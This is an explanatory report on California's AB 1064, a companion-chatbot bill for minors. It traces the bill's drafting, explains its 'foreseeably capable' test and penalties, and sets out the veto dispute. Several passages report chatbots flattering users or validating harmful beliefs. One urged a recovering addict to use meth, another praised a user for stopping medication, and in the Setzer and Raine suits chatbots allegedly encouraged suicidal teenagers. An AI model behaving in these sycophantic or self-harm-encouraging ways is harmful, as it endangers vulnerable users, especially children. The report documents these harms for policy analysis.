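# California's AB 1064, the LEAD for Kids Act, and Governor Newsom's 2025 veto

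## The reported harms and the bill's path through the Legislature

AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, was a California bill on children's use of companion chatbots. It would have barred companies and public agencies from offering anyone under 18 a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. The Legislature passed the bill in September 2025 by large majorities in both houses, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October.

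### Companion chatbots and sycophancy

A companion chatbot is an AI system that talks in ordinary language and can sustain a humanlike relationship with a user over many conversations, as a friend, romantic partner, mentor or therapist. Replika's maker advertises companionship "with no judgment, drama, or social anxiety involved". Character.AI lets users build their own characters or choose from ones based on celebrities, fictional heroes or invented therapists. It had more than 28 million monthly users, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1064* (2025), a staff analysis for the bill's first hearing that April. The staff also cited a Washington Post figure that the average user of the Character.AI app spent 93 minutes a day talking to a chatbot in September 2024, 18 minutes more than the average TikTok user spent on TikTok.

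General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also become companions, although their makers market them for a wide range of tasks. They write in the first person, use emotional language, and can recall earlier conversations. A teenager who opens ChatGPT for homework can go on to talk about a bad day, and the chatbot may bring it up the next day. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's later analysis, *SB 1119* (2026), made this point and noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promoted ChatGPT as able to "act like a friend". This matters for AB 1064 because a law confined to products sold as companions would have missed the chatbot in one of the two cases that legislators cited.

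Much of the worry about both kinds of product centres on sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with, flatter or validate its user at the expense of truth or safety. Sycophancy arises from how developers train these systems. They first train a language model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text. Then people rate the model's answers, and developers tune it to make answers like the well-rated ones more probable. Because people tend to rate agreement well, an answer that confirms what the user already believes can earn a good score even if it is false, so the tuning makes the model more likely to confirm users' beliefs.

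Legislative staff cited examples of harmful chatbot replies, which are reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1064* (2025), an online record of the bill's texts, analyses and votes. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2025) describes a test in which a chatbot responded to Pedro, a taxi driver who was trying to quit methamphetamine but was thinking of using it again to stay alert at work. The chatbot urged him to take "a small hit". In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew part of an update to GPT-4o four days after release because the chatbot had become too flattering. It had congratulated one user who wrote that they had stopped taking medication.

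Better measurements came after the veto, when Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in March 2026 that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often on average than answers from crowdsourced humans did. After a single exchange with a sycophantic system, participants were less willing to take responsibility and repair a quarrel, and more certain that they had been right. They also trusted such systems more, which gives companies a commercial reason to leave the sycophancy in place. The research did not focus on children. The staff's claim that children are easier to lead is plausible, but they did not measure it.

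### The two cases in the bill's findings

When legislators rewrote AB 1064 in September 2025, they added a list of findings that named two lawsuits.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot that he had named after Daenerys Targaryen, a character in *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in federal court in Orlando in October 2024. She alleges that the chatbot made sexual advances to her son, that no one warned her of his suicidal thoughts, and that the chatbot encouraged him to act on them. In messages that the New York Times printed, however, when Sewell wrote of suicide, the chatbot replied in character that it would not let him hurt himself. The chatbot never dropped the role or pointed him towards help in the exchange that the Assembly Committee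 on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, and on his last night, when he talked of coming home to the character, it urged him to come.

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025. The lawsuit alleges that over several months he became deeply dependent on ChatGPT, and that it validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family, gave him information about methods and helped him draft a suicide note. The New York Times reported the case on 26 August 2025, ten days before legislators added it to the bill.

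Both sets of claims were untested when the Legislature voted, and the staff analysis for the September votes still listed Garcia's suit as pending. The litigation against OpenAI has since grown. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated suits at 33 on 1 December 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* treats as unresolved whether the law can hold the developer responsible. The companies also changed their products. OpenAI announced on 2 September 2025 that parents would be able to link their accounts to their teenagers' and receive a notice when the system detected acute distress. On 29 October, sixteen days after the veto, Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18.

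The bill's findings claim more than the two lawsuits they describe can establish. They use the word "allegedly" in describing each case, but the opening finding states that companion chatbots "have already caused documented harms", and a later one attributes those harms directly to the companies' design choices. The findings are also not independent of the campaign for the bill, since several of their sentences match a letter from its supporters almost word for word. They are best read as an argument for the bill, and the accounts of the two deaths as grave reports that no court had yet examined at trial.

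### The author, the sponsor and the sponsor's evidence

The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was a Democratic member of the Assembly and chaired its Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. AB 1064 had its first hearing before that committee, whose staff wrote several of the analyses that any account of the bill depends on. These analyses quote opponents at length, but they are likely to present her side well.

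The bill's sponsor was Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that promotes a bill and often helps draft it. Common Sense Media also supplied the most quoted number in the debate. Its coalition wrote to legislators that by May 2025 nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions and more than half used them regularly. About a third used them for social or relational purposes. Roughly a third of users reported negative experiences, and the coalition counted choosing to confide serious matters in an AI instead of a person as one of these.

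The letter, as CalMatters reproduces it, gives no sample size, no account of how the survey recruited respondents and no definition of "AI companion". The missing definition is the most serious gap because, in the same passage, the coalition wrote that seven in ten teenagers had used general AI applications, slightly below the share who had tried companions. The two figures may come from different dates. Or many respondents may have counted ChatGPT as a companion, in which case the companion figure reflects chatbot use in general more than the use of artificial friends.

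The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave lower figures in its July 2026 analysis of SB 1119, the bill that became the successor law. It reported that roughly half of teenagers used companion chatbots, 24% of them at least weekly and 11% daily. It is unclear whether these figures correct the sponsor's number, because they come from a February 2025 report by Minnesota's attorney general, and in April 2025 the committee's staff had cited the same page of that report for teenagers' use of "chatbots", without the word "companion". Neither the sponsor's number nor the committee's figures establish how many children use a chatbot as a companion in the sense that AB 1064 gave the term. Both support the weaker claim that chatbot use was already common among teenagers, and habitual for a sizeable minority.

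Common Sense Media also tested chatbots and told legislators in a letter that Meta AI, Character.AI and others "easily produce harmful sexual content, stereotypes, and dangerous 'advice'". The letter left out how many conversations the testers held, what they typed, whether they posed as children and how often the chatbots refused. Such tests can show that a failure is possible, which matters for a bill based on what a chatbot was foreseeably capable of doing, but they do not show how often an ordinary child would encounter the failure.

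### From a standards board to a single prohibition

The bill that Bauer-Kahan introduced on 20 February 2025 was much larger than the one Newsom vetoed. It would have created a nine-member LEAD for Kids Standards Board inside a state agency to regulate AI systems that children were likely to use. The model was the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk and regulates each tier differently. The board was to write criteria for four tiers:

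- **Prohibited risk:** the likely harms outweigh the benefits. This tier included companion chatbots likely to foster emotional attachment or to manipulate a child harmfully, and systems that gave children social scores. Developers would have had to keep children away from these products.
- **High risk:** the benefits may outweigh the harms. Software for grading or disciplining pupils and for aiming advertisements at children fell here, and developers would have had to assess it before and after release.
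- **Moderate and low risk:** the benefits clearly outweigh the harms, or few harms are foreseeable.

Developers would also have had to register their products, label them, report incidents and submit to independent audits.

Cost was the recorded reason for dropping this version of the bill. The agency that would have housed the board expected it to cost between $7.5 million and $15 million a year. Registration fees might have covered some of that later, but not the start-up costs. On 14 May the Assembly Appropriations Committee moved the bill to its suspense file, where it holds costly bills for a later decision, and on 23 May it released the bill without the board. Supporters wrote that Bauer-Kahan had accepted the cuts because of "the state's current fiscal challenges". The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had separately objected to giving nine unelected people such wide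 powers.

With the board went the tiers, the registry, the labels, the audits and the incident reports. The whole high-risk category disappeared too, so the bill no longer touched grading software or advertising. What had been the prohibited tier became a direct ban on "covered products" intended for children. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 15 July, sets out this version. One kind of covered product was a companion chatbot that could foreseeably attempt therapy with a child, cause a harmful emotional attachment or manipulate the child into harmful behaviour. The other was any AI system used for one of four purposes:

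- collecting a child's biometric data, such as face or voice patterns, for anything beyond an identity check with a parent's consent;
- giving a child a social score, meaning a rating of behaviour or personal traits likely to count against the child unfairly;
- assessing a child's emotional state outside medical care;
- scraping images of children's faces from the internet or surveillance footage without a parent's consent.

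Industry groups challenged several of these points. On emotion, they cited a study by Liu and colleagues (2022) in which primary-school pupils discussed books with a deliberately humanlike chatbot that asked about their feelings. Those pupils saw more value in the reading than a control group did. The bill at this stage also required consent before a developer trained a covered product on a child's personal information. The groups replied that companies gather training data from the internet in bulk and cannot check each item for a child's information. At the July hearing, Bauer-Kahan agreed to remove the consent provisions and to limit the rule on face images to cases where the company knew the face was a child's. A separate clause against knowingly or recklessly training covered products on children's data stayed in the bill until September.

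The amendments of 5 September removed that clause, the protections for whistleblowers and all four of the non-chatbot bans. The only remaining prohibition was on making companion chatbots available to children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of any of six kinds of behaviour. The Assembly's analysis attributes the deletions to "opposition concerns". Supporters again mentioned the state's finances, but that explanation fits May better than September, because the Department of Justice estimated its enforcement costs at about $500,000 or less both before and after the September amendments.

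Legislative staff described the September amendments as a significant narrowing of the bill. The amendments removed most of the technologies it had covered, but they probably extended its reach over chatbots, which remained. Under the definition the Senate Appropriations Committee had adopted a week earlier, on 29 August, a companion chatbot had to maintain a persona offering companionship or claim to provide therapy. ChatGPT in ordinary use might well have fallen outside that definition. The September text replaced the persona requirement with a definition adapted from a New York law and based on what the chatbot does in conversation. Assembly staff wrote that the new definition covered general-purpose chatbots, including the version of ChatGPT in the Raine case. The new text also dropped the condition that a product be intended for children, so it was enough that an operator made it available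 to them. The industry coalition stayed opposed, now arguing mainly that the bill would shut minors out of general-purpose AI.

### The votes and the missing override

The Assembly first passed the bill on 2 June, in its "covered products" form, by 59 votes to 12. Juan Alanis was the only Republican in favour. The Senate passed the final version on 10 September by 31 to 6. The three Republicans in favour were Megan Dahle, Shannon Grove and Suzette Valladares. Dahle had voted against the bill in committee twelve days earlier. On 11 September the Assembly accepted the Senate's amendments by 60 to 8. Alanis again voted yes, as did three Republicans who had opposed the bill in June: Leticia Castillo, Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez. Dixon had also voted no in all three Assembly committees. The roll calls do not show whether the shorter text or the news of Adam Raine's death changed these votes.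 No Democrat voted against the bill on the floor of either house, though a few did not vote.

Overriding a governor's veto in California takes a two-thirds vote in each house, which is 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. AB 1064 had passed with 60 votes in the Assembly and 31 in the Senate, but neither house tried to override the veto. The veto stayed on the Assembly's file for three months, until the Assembly removed it on 22 January 2026. The legislative history on CalMatters lists no reason for the removal.

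The most likely explanation is political, though this is an inference. Voting for a bill carries much less political risk for a Democrat than voting to overrule a Democratic governor, so an override would have had less support than the bill received in September. Newsom had also promised to work with legislators on another bill in 2026, and Bauer-Kahan was by then better placed to bargain over that bill than to revive the old one. By July, she and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks were carrying AB 2023, a companion measure to SB 1119.

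## What the bill would have prohibited and how its test worked

The version of AB 1064 that reached Newsom would have barred operators, meaning those who make companion chatbots available to users, from offering one to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of any of six listed kinds of behaviour. AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces this one-sentence prohibition along with the bill's findings, definitions and remedies. To find a violation, a court would have had to decide that the product was a companion chatbot, that the user was a child, and that the chatbot was foreseeably capable of at least one of the six behaviours.

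The bill would have covered operators that had not built their own language model, so a small firm running a character app on a larger company's model would have been responsible for what that model could do.

### Which products were companion chatbots

Under the bill, a generative AI system was a companion chatbot only if it simulated a "sustained humanlike relationship" with a user by means of all three of these features:

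- It retains information about earlier interactions and the user's preferences, to personalise the conversation and encourage the user to keep engaging.
- It asks emotional questions that the user did not invite and that go beyond answering the user's prompt.
- It sustains a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

Because the bill covered only products with all three features, an operator could have avoided it by removing one of them for users under 18. Memory is probably the easiest to switch off, but it is unclear how much of it an operator would have had to remove. The bill refers to "prior interactions or user sessions". If an interaction is a whole conversation, a chatbot that starts afresh each time does not have the feature. But the bill lists interactions and sessions separately, which suggests that an interaction could be smaller, such as a single question and answer. In that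 case nearly every chatbot has the feature, because it has to keep track of earlier messages in a conversation to reply sensibly.

In one of the bill's findings, legislators criticised personalisation that is "unrelated to task performance or information retrieval initiated by a user". A court might have concluded from this that they did not mean to cover a tutor that remembers a pupil's reading level, but the definition itself makes no such exception.

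Three kinds of system fell outside the definition whatever their features:

- systems that a business uses solely for customer service, or strictly to give information about its own products and accounts;
- systems "solely designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance;
- systems that a business uses solely for internal purposes or its employees' productivity.

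The exclusion for research and technical assistance depended on how a company designed and advertised its product, so a tool might have qualified even if it would readily discuss loneliness or self-harm when a user brought them up. New York avoided this gap in a 2026 law on chatbots and minors. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), that law exempts such a tool only if it cannot respond on topics outside its purpose. The California bill's exclusions for customer service and internal use mentioned only businesses, although public agencies could also be operators. A city's enquiry service therefore could not have relied on them, but it would rarely have had all three features anyway.

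### Who counted as a child

The bill defined a child as any California resident under 18. Before 1 January 2027, the prohibition would have applied only if the operator had actual knowledge that the user was a child. From that date, it would have applied to every child unless the operator had "reasonably determined" that the user was not one.

The later rule would have made the operator, rather than the child, bear the risk when a child's age was unknown. If a 15-year-old had signed up without giving her age and the operator had made no effort to find out, the bill would not have protected her in 2026 but would have in 2027. The definition of a child excluded adults, so an operator would not have broken the law merely by failing to check an adult's age. In practice, though, the operator would have needed some form of age assurance, meaning any method of working out whether a user is a child,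 to tell which of its users of unknown age were children.

The actual-knowledge rule was the weaker protection. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that some child safety groups objected to the same standard in SB 243, Senator Steve Padilla's companion chatbot law, which Newsom signed the day he vetoed AB 1064. Actual knowledge is hard for companies to obtain, and they can more easily say they did not have it.

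Tosney's *Governor's Veto* (2025), an Assembly staff analysis, explains that legislators took the two-stage rule from SB 976, a 2024 law on "addictive feeds" for minors. The Senate's floor analysis of AB 1064 notes that a court had blocked SB 976 while litigation continued.

The bill did not name a method for determining age. One possibility was the age signal created by AB 1043, another 2025 California law. From 2027, parents will be able to set a child's phone or computer to send apps an age bracket, and developers must treat that signal as the main indicator of age, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A signal of "18 or over" would probably have supported a reasonable determination, but it is much less clear that a birth date typed in by the user would have.

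### The six behaviours

If the product was a companion chatbot and the user was a child, the case turned on whether the chatbot was foreseeably capable of any of the following:

1. Encouraging the child towards self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drugs, alcohol or disordered eating.
2. Offering the child mental health therapy without direct supervision by a licensed or credentialed professional, or discouraging the child from getting help from a professional or a suitable adult.
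3. Encouraging the child to harm others or take part in illegal activity, including the creation of child sexual abuse material.
4. Engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions with the child.
5. Putting validation of the user's beliefs, preferences or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety.
6. Optimising engagement in a way that overrides the safety guardrails required by the first five items.

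Sycophancy, the fifth item, is probably the hardest to rule out. Tosney describes it as "excessive sycophancy", but the word "excessive" does not appear in the bill. Sycophancy arises from the ordinary way developers tune chatbots, so most will sometimes give in to a child who insists that a wrong answer is right. The item's literal wording covers both this and validating suicidal thoughts.

The item on engagement has a drafting problem because it refers to "required safety guardrails" in the first five items, which describe only behaviours to avoid. A chatbot that overrides such guardrails to keep a child talking would normally already be capable of one of those behaviours, so the item adds little, but its wording affects the meaning of the whole test.

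### What "foreseeably capable" required

Under the "unless … not foreseeably capable" test, an operator could not have offered a chatbot to children if the chatbot could foreseeably behave towards a child in any one of the six ways.

The operator would have broken the law by making the chatbot available, even if no child had received a harmful reply. The text sets no threshold for how often a failure must occur, and it contains no defence for taking reasonable care and no credit for passing a safety test. It also doesn't specify who had the burden of proof. Courts often require the party relying on an exception to prove that it applies, so an operator might have had to prove that its chatbot would not foreseeably behave in a given way.

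On a strict reading, the bill would have barred an operator from offering a chatbot to children if it could predict any failure, however rare. Language models would struggle to meet this standard because they choose words by probability, so developers can make a bad answer very unlikely but not impossible. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in one out of every million conversations with children, and children have a million conversations with it each month. If the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a month is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Over a year it is above 99.99%, so the operator could predict that some child would receive such a reply, even without knowing which one.

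The wording gives this reading considerable support. "Capable" ordinarily describes what a thing can do, so a chatbot that fails once in a million conversations is still capable of failing. Legislators also wrote "reasonably" into the age rule but left it out of the capability test, and courts often treat such a difference as deliberate.

The narrower reading borrows from negligence law, where foreseeability limits liability. A driver has to guard against a child running into the road near a school, but not against every imaginable accident. For chatbots, the question would be whether a listed behaviour was reasonably likely in ordinary use, given the operator's safeguards. Common Sense Media's fact sheet *LEAD for Kids Act* described the bill in roughly these terms, as restricting chatbots for minors "unless they have guardrails to protect against harm". The bill's reference to "required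 safety guardrails" and the concern in one finding about chatbots without "adequate" protections also support this reading, because requiring adequate guardrails makes most sense if a chatbot that has them can pass.

Another argument for the narrower reading is that the strict one makes the word "foreseeably" almost redundant. The six behaviours are all known failures of language models. If knowing that a behaviour is possible is enough to make it foreseeable, almost all of them are foreseeable, and the drafters could have written "capable" alone.

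Legislative staff described the bill's test inconsistently. Tosney wrote in one place of chatbots "foreseeably capable" of the listed behaviour, and elsewhere of chatbots that "foreseeably engage" in it. The Senate's floor analysis, as it appears in CalMatters, refers to chatbots that "cannot foreseeably engage" in it. "Engage" suggests a test of what a chatbot would be expected to do, while "capable" and "cannot" suggest a test of what it could do.

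Even on the narrower reading, the bill would have differed from ordinary negligence law. A person who sues for negligence must show both that the harm was foreseeable and that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. AB 1064 used foreseeability without requiring a failure to take reasonable care. An operator that had taken every sensible precaution but still expected occasional failures would have had to persuade a court to read a reasonable-care defence into the text. The strict reading is closer to the wording of the prohibition, and a cautious operator would probably have planned for it.

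The bill's findings would have made the operator's position harder on either reading. Legislators wrote that unlimited conversational turns had been shown to weaken safety guardrails, and that research and industry statements confirmed that safeguards work less well in long conversations and when users express distress indirectly. They cited no particular research. Still, an operator that let children talk to its chatbot for hours would have had difficulty arguing that a failure late in a conversation was unforeseeable, because the law itself described the problem. The operator's own testing could also have been used against it. If it simulated 100,000 conversations and found one that encouraged disordered eating, that result would have been good evidence that the behaviour was foreseeable.

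### Three invented products

One example is a role-play app whose characters remember the user, ask whether she is lonely and discuss her family and friends. It has all three features and fits no exclusion. If the user has entered a birth date that makes her 15, the operator has good reason to know she is a child. The app would almost certainly fail the strict test. It would probably fail the narrower one too unless its filters were very good, since romance and violence are common in the stories people tell on such apps.

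The bill has no exception for fiction, however, and it is unclear how a court would have treated a pirate character who urges the user's character to attack a ship. The court could have held that "encouraging the child" means encouraging the real child to do something real, but the bill does not make that distinction.

A general-purpose chatbot with memory is harder to classify. Suppose it recalls that a 16-year-old was worried about an exam and asks the next day how he is feeling. If he then talks about his parents' divorce, the chatbot has shown all three features. Another 16-year-old uses the same chatbot only to balance chemical equations. The definition refers to a relationship "with a user", so a court could have considered each user separately and decided that the product was a companion chatbot only for the first. But the prohibition applies to making a companion chatbot available,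 which suggests that the product should be classified the same way for everyone, based on its general behaviour. The exclusion for research and technical assistance would not have covered the chatbot, because the company sells it for many other purposes.

If the bill covered the chatbot, the outcome would probably have depended on how the court read the bill. Under the strict reading, the operator could not have offered the chatbot to either boy. Under the narrower one, the court would have examined how well the chatbot's safeguards held up in long conversations. The operator might also have offered children a version without memory or unprompted emotional questions, which would arguably not have been a companion chatbot even if the adult version was.

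The third product is a homework tool that does not carry information from one session to the next. If "prior interactions" means earlier conversations, the tool lacks the memory feature and the bill does not apply, even if the tool could foreseeably give a child dangerous advice. This result fits Bauer-Kahan's statement in *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, a web page about an earlier version of the bill, that it was "not going after" chatbots' benefits for learning.

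The answer becomes less certain if the company adds a memory of which topics the pupil finds difficult. To meet the test, the tool would still need to ask unprompted emotional questions and sustain a personal dialogue, but a friendly tutor might do both with an anxious pupil. The company could then have argued that homework help counts as "research or technical assistance". That argument might have failed, because the text does not mention education.

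### Penalties and private suits

The Attorney General could have sued an operator for $25,000 per violation, attorney's fees, and a court order to stop the violations. Because the bill set a fixed sum rather than a maximum, a court would have had little room to reduce the penalty for a minor failure except by counting fewer violations.

The bill did not define a violation, so the total would have depended heavily on how a court counted violations. Suppose 10,000 children in California each hold 50 conversations with an unlawful chatbot, and 20 of those 500,000 conversations contain one of the listed behaviours.

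| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Total penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| The decision to offer the chatbot to children | 1 | $25,000 |
| Each conversation containing a listed behaviour | 20 | $500,000 |
| Each child who uses the chatbot | 10,000 | $250 million |
| Each conversation with a child | 500,000 | $12.5 billion |

Counting violations by child fits the wording best, because the bill would have prohibited operators from making the chatbot available "to a child". The prohibition did not require a harmful reply, so counting only harmful conversations fits poorly. A June 2026 draft of the successor bill was more explicit, setting penalties per violation and per child, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A company assessing AB 1064 in 2025 had no such guidance and would have had difficulty planning for penalties that could range from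 $25,000 to several billion dollars.

The state expected to enforce the law with a small staff. The Department of Justice asked for one deputy attorney general, one legal secretary and $100,000 for expert consultants, according to the Senate's floor analysis in CalMatters. Much of the enforcement might therefore have fallen to families, who could have sued under the bill's private right of action without waiting for a public official. A child who suffered "actual harm" from a violation, or a parent or guardian on the child's behalf, could have sued for actual damages, punitive damages, attorney's fees and a court order.

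The bill set no fixed sum per violation for these suits. In an analysis of a spring 2025 version, which appears in CalMatters, Assembly Judiciary Committee staff compared the suits to traditional injury claims, in which the person suing has to prove harm and its cause. The staff thought "actual harm" could include emotional, psychological and developmental injury. But they relied partly on a definition of "adverse impact" that later amendments removed, so a court would have had less basis for that reading in the final text.

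Causation could also have been disputed. Suppose a chatbot was foreseeably capable of sexual conversation but never had one with a particular boy, who instead lost sleep and withdrew from his friends because he could not stop talking to it. The operator would have broken the law by making the chatbot available to him, and he would not have been harmed without access to it. His parents could have argued that the harm resulted from the violation. The operator would have replied that the harm had to come from one of the six behaviours. The bill's text does not settle which interpretation is correct.

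## The dispute over a ban on minors' use, and Newsom's veto

The main opposition to AB 1064 came from a coalition of business groups under the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association for technology companies. The coalition argued that the bill would in practice ban everyone under 18 from general-purpose chatbots. It said that the bill's definition covered these chatbots and that operators, unable to rule out every listed behaviour, would shut minors out to avoid being sued. Supporters replied that the bill listed only a few grave harms, exempted ordinary tools, and required companies to make a product safe before children used it. Newsom agreed with the coalition's central point, so any judgement of the veto depends largely on how well the bill's text supports the coalition's argument.

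### Did the definition cover general-purpose chatbots?

In a veto request of 19 September 2025, CCIA (2025) and its allies discussed the three features that defined a companion chatbot under the bill. They wrote that most chatbots retain some context and that most will discuss personal matters if a user raises them. The third feature was asking unprompted "emotion-based" questions, a term the bill did not define. The coalition thought that a chatbot checking whether a user needed anything might qualify, because a desire can count as an emotion. It thought a chatbot might also qualify if it prompted a child to write about her mental state in a journal, a practice mental health professionals often recommend.

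The coalition was right that the bill could cover general-purpose chatbots. Legislators intended this, and wrote in a finding reproduced by AGORA that companion features regularly appear in products not meant to meet social needs.

But the coalition overstated the bill's reach by suggesting it might cover "effectively all chatbots". The bill applied only to products with all three features, and few judges would call "Do you need anything else?" an emotional question. The journal example is better, since a chatbot that remembers a child, asks how she feels and discusses her answers has all three.

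The coalition also claimed, in a statement that *Governor's Veto* quotes, that the bill would "fundamentally break" the technology behind systems that adults use, arguing that a chatbot cannot be separated from its underlying model. The bill's text gives little support to this claim. The bill restricted what operators could make available to children, so an operator could have kept the same model for adults.

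### Could an operator have passed the test?

The coalition gave three examples of questions that would put an operator at risk. In one, a user with an undisclosed eating disorder asks for weight-loss tips, and the chatbot gives advice that would help most people but encourages her disorder. In another, a seven-year-old asks whether Santa is real, and in the third, a child asks whether a sick parent will die.

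The weight-loss example is the weakest. The bill referred to "encouraging the child to engage in" disordered eating, and sensible advice about meals does not ordinarily do that, even if it affects one reader badly. A harder case would be a girl who asks for a dangerously strict diet and says it is for a character in a story.

The Santa example fits the bill's text well. A chatbot that tells a child that Santa is real puts the child's belief ahead of factual accuracy, and the bill made no exception for harmless beliefs. An operator could train the chatbot to send the child to her parents instead, but on a strict reading, the operator would have to be confident that the chatbot always did so.

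The question about the sick parent presents a false choice between comfort and a cold prognosis. A chatbot could truthfully say that it does not know and suggest talking to a relative or the doctor.

Supporters answered that the bill contained a closed list of the most harmful behaviours. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, said in StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots* that it was "extremely reasonable" to keep a product from children if it promoted self-harm or disordered eating. This is a strong defence of most of the list, but not of sycophancy, which can be as trivial as the Santa answer. Weiss was also describing a product that promotes these things, while the bill's test was whether a product was foreseeably capable of promoting them. On a strict reading of that test, the coalition would have been right even without its examples,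 though it probably would not have been on the narrower reading.

### Would operators have shut minors out?

The coalition predicted that California's students would lose customised tutors, translation tools and help learning languages. NetChoice, another technology trade association, argued in *One Big Beautiful Veto Request* (Lilly, 2025) that companies would stop making products for children, who would then use products designed only for adults. Bauer-Kahan told Axios after the veto that the bill "would have still allowed for educational tools for children".

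The bill's text supports her on this point. An operator could have offered minors a version without the companion features instead of perfecting its chatbot or banning them. A translation tool, for example, can usually work without asking children about their feelings. Lilly's concern about adult products is also weaker from 2027, when the stricter age rule would have applied, although some children would still have got past the age checks.

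The bill did not require companies to ban minors, but the coalition's prediction that cautious companies would do so remains plausible. The large and unpredictable penalties would have given companies a reason to withdraw more than the bill required, and Character.AI later banned under-18s without any such law. Under a strict reading of the bill, though, it is more likely that minors would have lost the personalised versions of general-purpose chatbots.

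The coalition's estimates of the cost to the state deserve less weight. It calculated that California could lose $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year in tax receipts by the end of the decade, assuming the state missed most of AI's economic benefits because most practical uses were effectively banned. A bill about children's access to companion chatbots was very unlikely to have that effect. In a more modest scenario, 2,000 AI jobs would leave the state, costing it up to $44 million a year. But the bill would have protected children living in California wherever the operator was based, so companies could not have avoided it by moving staff to Texas.

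### Objections to earlier versions

Some of the industry's objections applied to text that legislators had removed by September. In its *Floor Alert* on the version that the Assembly passed in June, CCIA objected that the bill did not define a "harmful ongoing emotional attachment". In July, CCIA (2025) warned that the bill covered customer service chatbots. In a letter of 18 August, CCIA (2025) and its allies explained that the bill's definition of a covered chatbot referred to a user's "social needs", which, under one theory, include affection and confirmation of one's behaviour. A technical support chatbot might therefore qualify if it was polite and told users they had followed the right steps. CCIA and its allies asked for an exclusion for customer service.

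These criticisms were reasonable, and legislators addressed them in the September amendments by dropping both phrases and adding the exclusion. The coalition acknowledged the exclusion in its veto request but still cited the technical support chatbot as an example of the bill's excessive reach. It also objected to the phrase "intended to be used", which was no longer in the bill.

An Associated Press report in Newsday gives another of the industry's examples, software that detects early signs of dyslexia. Such software would be a companion chatbot only if it also formed a humanlike relationship with the child. The objection fits the June version of the bill better, because that version restricted the collection of children's biometric data, and a screening program might analyse a child's voice.

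### The First Amendment

The coalition also argued that the bill was unconstitutional. The First Amendment protects a right to receive information, which minors also have. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court treated the games as protected speech and found that California had not shown a strong enough link between them and harm to children. In June, before legislators added the findings about the Setzer and Raine cases, CCIA wrote that AB 1064 likewise rested on "evidence-free moral concerns".

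Lilly objected to the item on sycophancy, arguing that it would make the government decide what was true and would burden religious expression. He overstated the bill when he said it required chatbots to "prioritize factual accuracy", since it only forbade putting validation ahead of accuracy. A chatbot could discuss a child's faith without judging whether it was true. Still, if a girl said that her dead grandmother was watching over her and the chatbot agreed, a court might have had to decide whether that was a question of fact.

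The bill's findings suggest a reply to the *Brown* argument by attributing the harms to companies' design choices, which would make the bill a rule about product safety more than about expression. Unlike a video game's script, which people write in advance, a chatbot's reply contains words that no one at the company chose.

A ruling in the Garcia case gave this reply some support. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in central Florida refused to dismiss the case on free speech grounds, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage".

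The ruling would have helped California only a little. Conway, a Florida trial judge, left the question open, and her decision does not bind California courts. As law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, she also let the company invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's output. The coalition relied on the same right. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free speech group FIRE, calls her analysis "cursory". The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

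Other courts had ruled both for and against state internet laws by the time the bill reached Newsom. Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills* (2025) reported that a federal judge had recently struck down two California laws on deepfakes, one of them under the First Amendment. But on 9 September a federal appeals court declined to block the age-verification rules in SB 976, the source of AB 1064's own age rule. In June the Supreme Court had upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on adult websites.

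AB 1064's age rule was probably less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than its list of chatbot behaviours. Within the list, the ban on sexually explicit interactions had the strongest legal basis, because the Supreme Court has long let states keep some sexual material from minors. The sycophancy item was the most vulnerable. A severability clause would have allowed a court to strike down one item and keep the others. Newsom did not raise the First Amendment in his veto message.

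### The campaigns for and against the bill

Opponents outspent supporters, but how much either side spent on AB 1064 itself is unknown. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, collected the following figures from state disclosures:

| Organisation | Position on AB 1064 | Lobbying in California, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---:|
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Nearly $200,000 |
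| TechNet | Opposed | Nearly $200,000 |
| CCIA | Opposed | $60,000 |
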